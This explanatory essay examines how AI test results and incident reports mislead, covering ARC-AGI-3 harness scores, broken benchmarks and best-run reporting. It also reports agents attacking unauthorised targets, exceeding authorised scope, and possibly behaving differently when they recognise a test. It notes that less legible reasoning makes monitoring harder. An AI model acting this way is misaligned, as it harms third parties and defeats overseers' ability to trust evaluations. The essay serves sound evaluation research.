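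Willison (2026) wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies" while testing models with their safety filters off. Scientific American's headline, *AI agents went rogue again*, named the agents instead. Both descriptions are defensible, but readers are more likely to blame the testers after reading the first and the models after reading the second. METR thinks settling such questions requires more evidence. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to establish, among other things, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether an agent would have gone further under different conditions. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months.

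### Whether incidents persuade more than scores, and mislead more

Incidents led some organisations to change their practices. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found suspicious transcripts, and AISI tightened its rules on internet access. But officials sometimes act without an incident. In April, a capability announcement brought American bank chiefs to a meeting with the Treasury Secretary. Engagious's focus groups found the Hugging Face story persuasive, but the public's fear of losing control of AI barely changed over the summer, perhaps because many people hadn't heard the story.

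People can also reasonably find an incident more persuasive than a score, because it provides different information. Someone who already accepted Mythos Preview's results in directed hacking tests would still have learned from AISI's report that a related model would sometimes attack people it had no instructions to attack.

None of these sources tested whether people remember the worst run and forget the rate, though it is plausible that they do. Some journalists did report the rate, and Scientific American, for instance, gave AISI's count of 10 runs in 122. A reader who remembers only the invented identities will probably think they were typical of Mythos 5, but AISI says most of the unsanctioned actions came from one agent's sustained activity.

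However, rates can mislead people, just as single dramatic runs can. Readers saw the blackmail study's 96% rate without the conditions that produced it. "Six runs in 141,006" sounds negligible, but at that rate a million similar runs would produce about 43 break-ins. If a company lost its customers' data in one of them, the successful runs would not reduce the harm.

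## What makes a test result informative or misleading

Benchmark scores, like rates, can mislead readers who don't know how testers got them. On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the nonprofit ARC Prize published two correct scores for the model on the same test, 62.7% and 99.9%.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The test, ARC-AGI-3, puts a model in a simple turn-based game that it has never seen, without instructions. The model has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the two scores came from different harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, these features preserved hidden reasoning between requests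 and condensed long histories.

Suppose a model works out on move 12 that a blue switch turns a bridge, after ruling out three other explanations. It writes down the rule but not the explanations it rejected. By move 30, a model in the standard harness may be testing those explanations again, while one with the adapter can still use its earlier reasoning.

ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it acts.

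| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run ($18,817 versus $26,098).

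ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies' models under the same conditions, and the adapter to measure how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. A business that plans to use those features would learn more from the adapter score. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the adapter as inaccessible to rival developers, while The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that any developer can use the features the adapter relies on. Both could be right, since a customer can switch these features on for Astra but a rival can't add them to its own model.

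### From a puzzle score to a claim about general AI

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported the model's 99.9% score but not its 62.7% on the standard harness. The results table compared the 99.9% with standard-harness scores of 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and mentioned the different settings only in a footnote. The comparison spread widely, and The Next Web admits that its own launch coverage repeated it without the caveat. Astra's 62.7% was still much higher than Sol's 7.8%.

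OpenAI had already objected to the 7.8% figure. According to The Decoder, the company argued that the official harness handicapped Sol by discarding its reasoning after each action, and claimed that with two extra settings, Sol beat Opus 5. So OpenAI's table compared Astra's score with reasoning preserved to a Sol score that OpenAI considered too low.

Some journalists were more careful. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, put both results in the headline. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* advised always quoting the 99.9% with a caveat. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, added the test conditions a day later, though she gave the standard score as 66%. François Chollet of ARC Prize had posted the same figure,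 which didn't match his organisation's table.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the launch briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He believed that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), but the company didn't formally claim this in its launch materials. ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched the benchmark, it had warned that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove that a system was AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

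The two organisations also define AGI differently. ARC Prize defines it as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Tests that use unfamiliar games are fairly relevant to the first definition but barely relevant to the second. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* noted that one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of economic work was missing from the launch. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tested Astra on a benchmark of workplace tasks from 44 occupations, and Astra did worse than Sol.

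### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

Some results are misleading because the test itself has errors. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, was a standard measure of programming ability until February 2026, when OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended abandoning it. OpenAI had audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these had automatic tests that rejected correct solutions.

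That is at least 16% of the whole benchmark ($0.276 \times 0.594 \approx 0.164$). A programmer who fixed every bug correctly, but couldn't guess what the faulty tests required, would score no more than about 84%. The best models' scores had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the approaching ceiling may have been most of the reason for what looked like a slowdown in AI. It may also explain why the AI Digest survey's median forecast of 88% for the end of 2025 seemed too optimistic. The forecasters may have judged AI's programming skill correctly but overestimated the quality of the test.

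The audit also found that models had trained on some of the problems and their solutions, which raises scores. Since the two errors work in opposite directions, a reader can't tell whether a score of 80.9% is too high or too low.

In the same article, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken. Even careful independent testers can miss such problems. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, describes checking its setup by reproducing the score that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. The match is good evidence that OpenAI reported its score honestly, but broken tasks would distort both testers' scores in the same way.

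Difficult mathematics has similar problems. Epoch AI's June 2026 revision of FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of its problems.

Faulty tasks matter more as models improve because they make up a larger share of the failures. Suppose ten of a benchmark's 100 tasks are impossible. They account for a sixth of the failures of a weak model that fails 60 tasks, but ten of the 12 failures of a strong model. Anyone studying the strong model's failures to find out what AI still can't do would mostly be looking at faulty tasks.

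### Scores near the maximum

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. ARC Prize's table shows that a benchmark can be saturated with one harness but not another. With the standard harness, Astra's scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on reasoning effort. With the adapter, all its scores were between 96.7% and 99.9%, so a reader who saw only those would think effort made almost no difference.

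A perfect score can also hide how much a model still can't do. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but only 39% on OpenAI's version with more recent software flaws. The newer flaws may have been harder, or Astra may have seen the older ones in training. Either way, ExploitBench couldn't measure the limits of Astra's ability. Saturated cyber benchmarks made Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 look alike for the same reason.

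### Noise and the choice of run

OpenAI changed several of Astra's published scores within hours of the launch. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the announcement. Astra's listed rate on an internal hallucination benchmark fell from 4.2% to 2%, then went back to 4.2%. The listed score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath's hardest tier went from 87.8% to 78%, then to 83%. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the model version, harness and run.

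The published FrontierMath percentages fit a set of 41 scored problems, so the fall from 87.8% to 78% amounts to four problems. If a model has an 83% chance of solving each problem, independently, its score on 41 problems has a standard deviation of about six percentage points. Changes of this size could therefore be due to chance, and so could many of the gaps between rival models that companies advertise.

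Reporting only the best run makes this worse. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving each of 41 problems. One run will score 80% on average, but the best of six will average about 88%. OpenAI said in its announcement that its scores are "the maximum at any effort". This probably explains another change that Forlini found. A draft sent to journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, ARC Prize's result at maximum effort, but the published version gave the higher result from the "high" setting.

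Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford call repeated testing in search of a better number "benchmaxxing". They also found that OpenAI's technical documentation for the hallucination benchmark didn't give the number of questions. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI considers late changes normal before a launch and would only require companies to say what they changed. Not every change favoured OpenAI, and no one can tell from archived copies alone whether the company was correcting errors or choosing flattering numbers. Chen's rule would help readers in either case.

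### Setups that understate ability

Testers can also make a model look weaker than it is. Sol's 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 understates what it could do with its memory intact. ARC Prize defended its standard approach as fair to all companies, but a model that depends on its hidden reasoning loses more in the standard harness than one that writes thorough notes.

Time limits can have the same effect. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 30.2%, but that a short testing window allowed only one effort level, "high". Astra gained eight points between "high" and "max", so Opus 5 might have improved too. According to The Next Web, Nvidia later built a harness, and Opus 5 cleared every level with it.

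But a higher score from a special harness isn't always a better measure of the model. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists results on the public games ranging from 5.2% for an adapted version of the OpenClaw agent software to 95.3% for a harness with "maximum human intelligence" built in. The second harness's designers presumably supplied much of the insight that the test is meant to measure.

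### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test could behave differently, as drivers do when they see a police car. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell which of 1,000 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved an AUROC of 0.83 and people achieved 0.92, where guessing gives 0.5.

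Whether a model recognises that it is being tested matters most in tests of propensity. Knowing that someone is watching usually doesn't help a model solve a hard problem, but the model can easily respond by leaving a password alone. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. Astra may respect limits much better, or it may be better at recognising this kind of test.

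Researchers often check a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's, partly because Astra solves problems with fewer written steps. A lack of such signs is therefore weaker evidence that Astra didn't suspect a test than it was for Sol, even though Astra's test results were more reassuring.

### Tasks that don't match the ability named

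A test has construct validity if it measures the ability its makers say it measures. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found common weaknesses in how researchers defined abilities, chose tasks and scored results. Only about 16% of the benchmark papers used statistical tests to compare models.

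Astra's hallucination scores show why definitions matter. OpenAI reported a rate of 4.2%, while Artificial Analysis reported 51%, down from 92% for Sol. OpenAI's figure apparently covers the model's misleading claims about its own capabilities, while Artificial Analysis's figure comes from a test of factual knowledge. Live Science gave both in one sentence, as though they measured the same thing. Someone who wants to know whether Astra invents historical dates would learn little from the 4.2%.

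The name ARC-AGI has the same problem. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the result impressive but not proof of AGI, "despite the name of the task". He expected Astra to have many problems with open-ended tasks. If the test had a different name, fewer readers would mistake a high score for general intelligence.

### What a score implies for the world

Even a valid test may reveal little about what will happen when people use a system. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that better models affect society only after companies have built useful products and people have changed how they work. This can take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Their example is GPT-4, which reportedly did better than 90% of test takers on the American bar exam. The exam requires a lot of legal knowledge but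 hardly tests some of the other skills lawyers need.

Capability and reliability can also come apart. A model that drafts a good contract nine times in ten is clearly capable of it, but a law firm may still have to check every draft. Astra's results fit this view quite well. It reached the top of several difficult benchmarks, yet on Artificial Analysis's general index it scored 61.2 to Sol's 60.9. (Live Science treats this as a contradiction of OpenAI's results, although OpenAI printed both index scores in its own table.)

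Scores still deserve attention because they can reveal dangers before harm occurs. OpenAI uses capability measurements to help decide on safeguards and release, and its SWE-bench Pro audit warns that flawed tests can misrepresent a model's safety. Anthropic used the same reasoning when it gave Mythos Preview to software companies first. If everyone had waited for losses to appear in crime statistics, the software would have been repaired too late.

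Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different uses. A forecaster predicting next year's employment should mostly follow Narayanan and Kapoor, because employers need reliability and change slowly. A hospital defending its network has more reason to act on a test result, because attackers can manage without reliability and ignore the procedures that slow employers down. Even then, a warning based on a test can be wrong. In biology, AI matched the top experts on a written test, but a later practical trial found no clear benefit to beginners.

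Nobody seems to have measured how often such warnings come true. A company whose model crosses a danger threshold could publish a forecast of what harm it expects without extra safeguards, and by when. Adding safeguards would make the forecast harder to judge, because if the harm never happened, the safeguards might have prevented it. But after several years, researchers would at least have a record to examine.

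### Developers, independent bodies and governments

Readers also need to know who ran a test.

| Tester | Access | Interest | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Full, including unreleased versions and models with safeguards off | Wants to sell the model | Publishes at launch |
| Independent body | Often depends on the developer before launch | Wants credibility, but also future access | Publishes between launch day and months later |
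| Government | Voluntary before release in the US; EU powers begin once a model is on the market | Wants security, but may also favour its own industry | May take months or publish nothing |

ARC Prize had early access to Astra, so it could publish its results on launch day. Its president, Greg Kamradt, also praised the model in OpenAI's announcement. That is a reason to look closely at the results, but ARC Prize also published the lower score and the full table. Marcus complained that enthusiasts had seen Astra in advance and sceptics hadn't. If companies choose early testers this way, first impressions will tend to be too favourable even when every tester is honest.

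Government tests don't help the public much if the results stay secret. The US government reviewed Astra before its release, but Brockman declined to explain how the review worked. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that it was voluntary and wasn't an official clearance. AISI published far more detail about Astra's attack on its Zero Energy network, including what the test left out, but not until three months after the launch.

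### Reporting a score

In a few sentences, a useful report of Astra's result could give the test conditions, the success rate, a human comparison and the main things ARC Prize didn't test. Astra scored 62.7% on unfamiliar games with the standard harness, compared with 7.8% for Sol, and Astra's score rose to 99.9% when it could keep its hidden reasoning. Each figure was the best of six settings. With its reasoning kept, Astra needed fewer moves than the typical successful human on 96% of levels. The games have fixed rules, and the test didn't cover office work or long projects with other people. Readers would still need an estimate of how much the scores vary between identical runs.

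ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games in ARC-AGI-3, but this doesn't mean that a typical person would score 100%. For an earlier test in the series, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) counted a puzzle as solvable if at least two people solved it, out of the two to ten who tried. Suppose five people attempt ten puzzles, each person solves six, and three people solve each puzzle. The group has solved 100%, but the average score is 60%. For ARC-AGI-3, about 500 members of the public took part, and the baseline for each level is the median number of moves among those who completed it. Astra's efficiency is therefore measured against people who succeeded, which makes it more impressive.

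Researchers have tested few of these practices on readers, and the best evidence concerns uncertainty. For *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles and colleagues ran five experiments with 5,780 people. Giving a numerical range around figures such as unemployment made people see them as less certain but reduced their trust only slightly. Companies would therefore probably lose little trust by publishing ranges, although AI scores may be different. No comparable experiment seems to have tested whether people judge AI more accurately after learning about the harness, the human baseline or the untested conditions. ARC Prize now labels the harness on its ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard, which helps only readers who know what a harness is.

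Most people will never read a leaderboard, so they depend on someone else to combine the results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does this for policymakers. It covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage them, and it describes surprising failures alongside impressive results. Its warning about an "evaluation gap" between test scores and real-world performance may be more useful to policymakers than any single score. But a report this long takes months to write, and the 2026 edition came out in February, before Mythos Preview, the summer's incidents and Astra.
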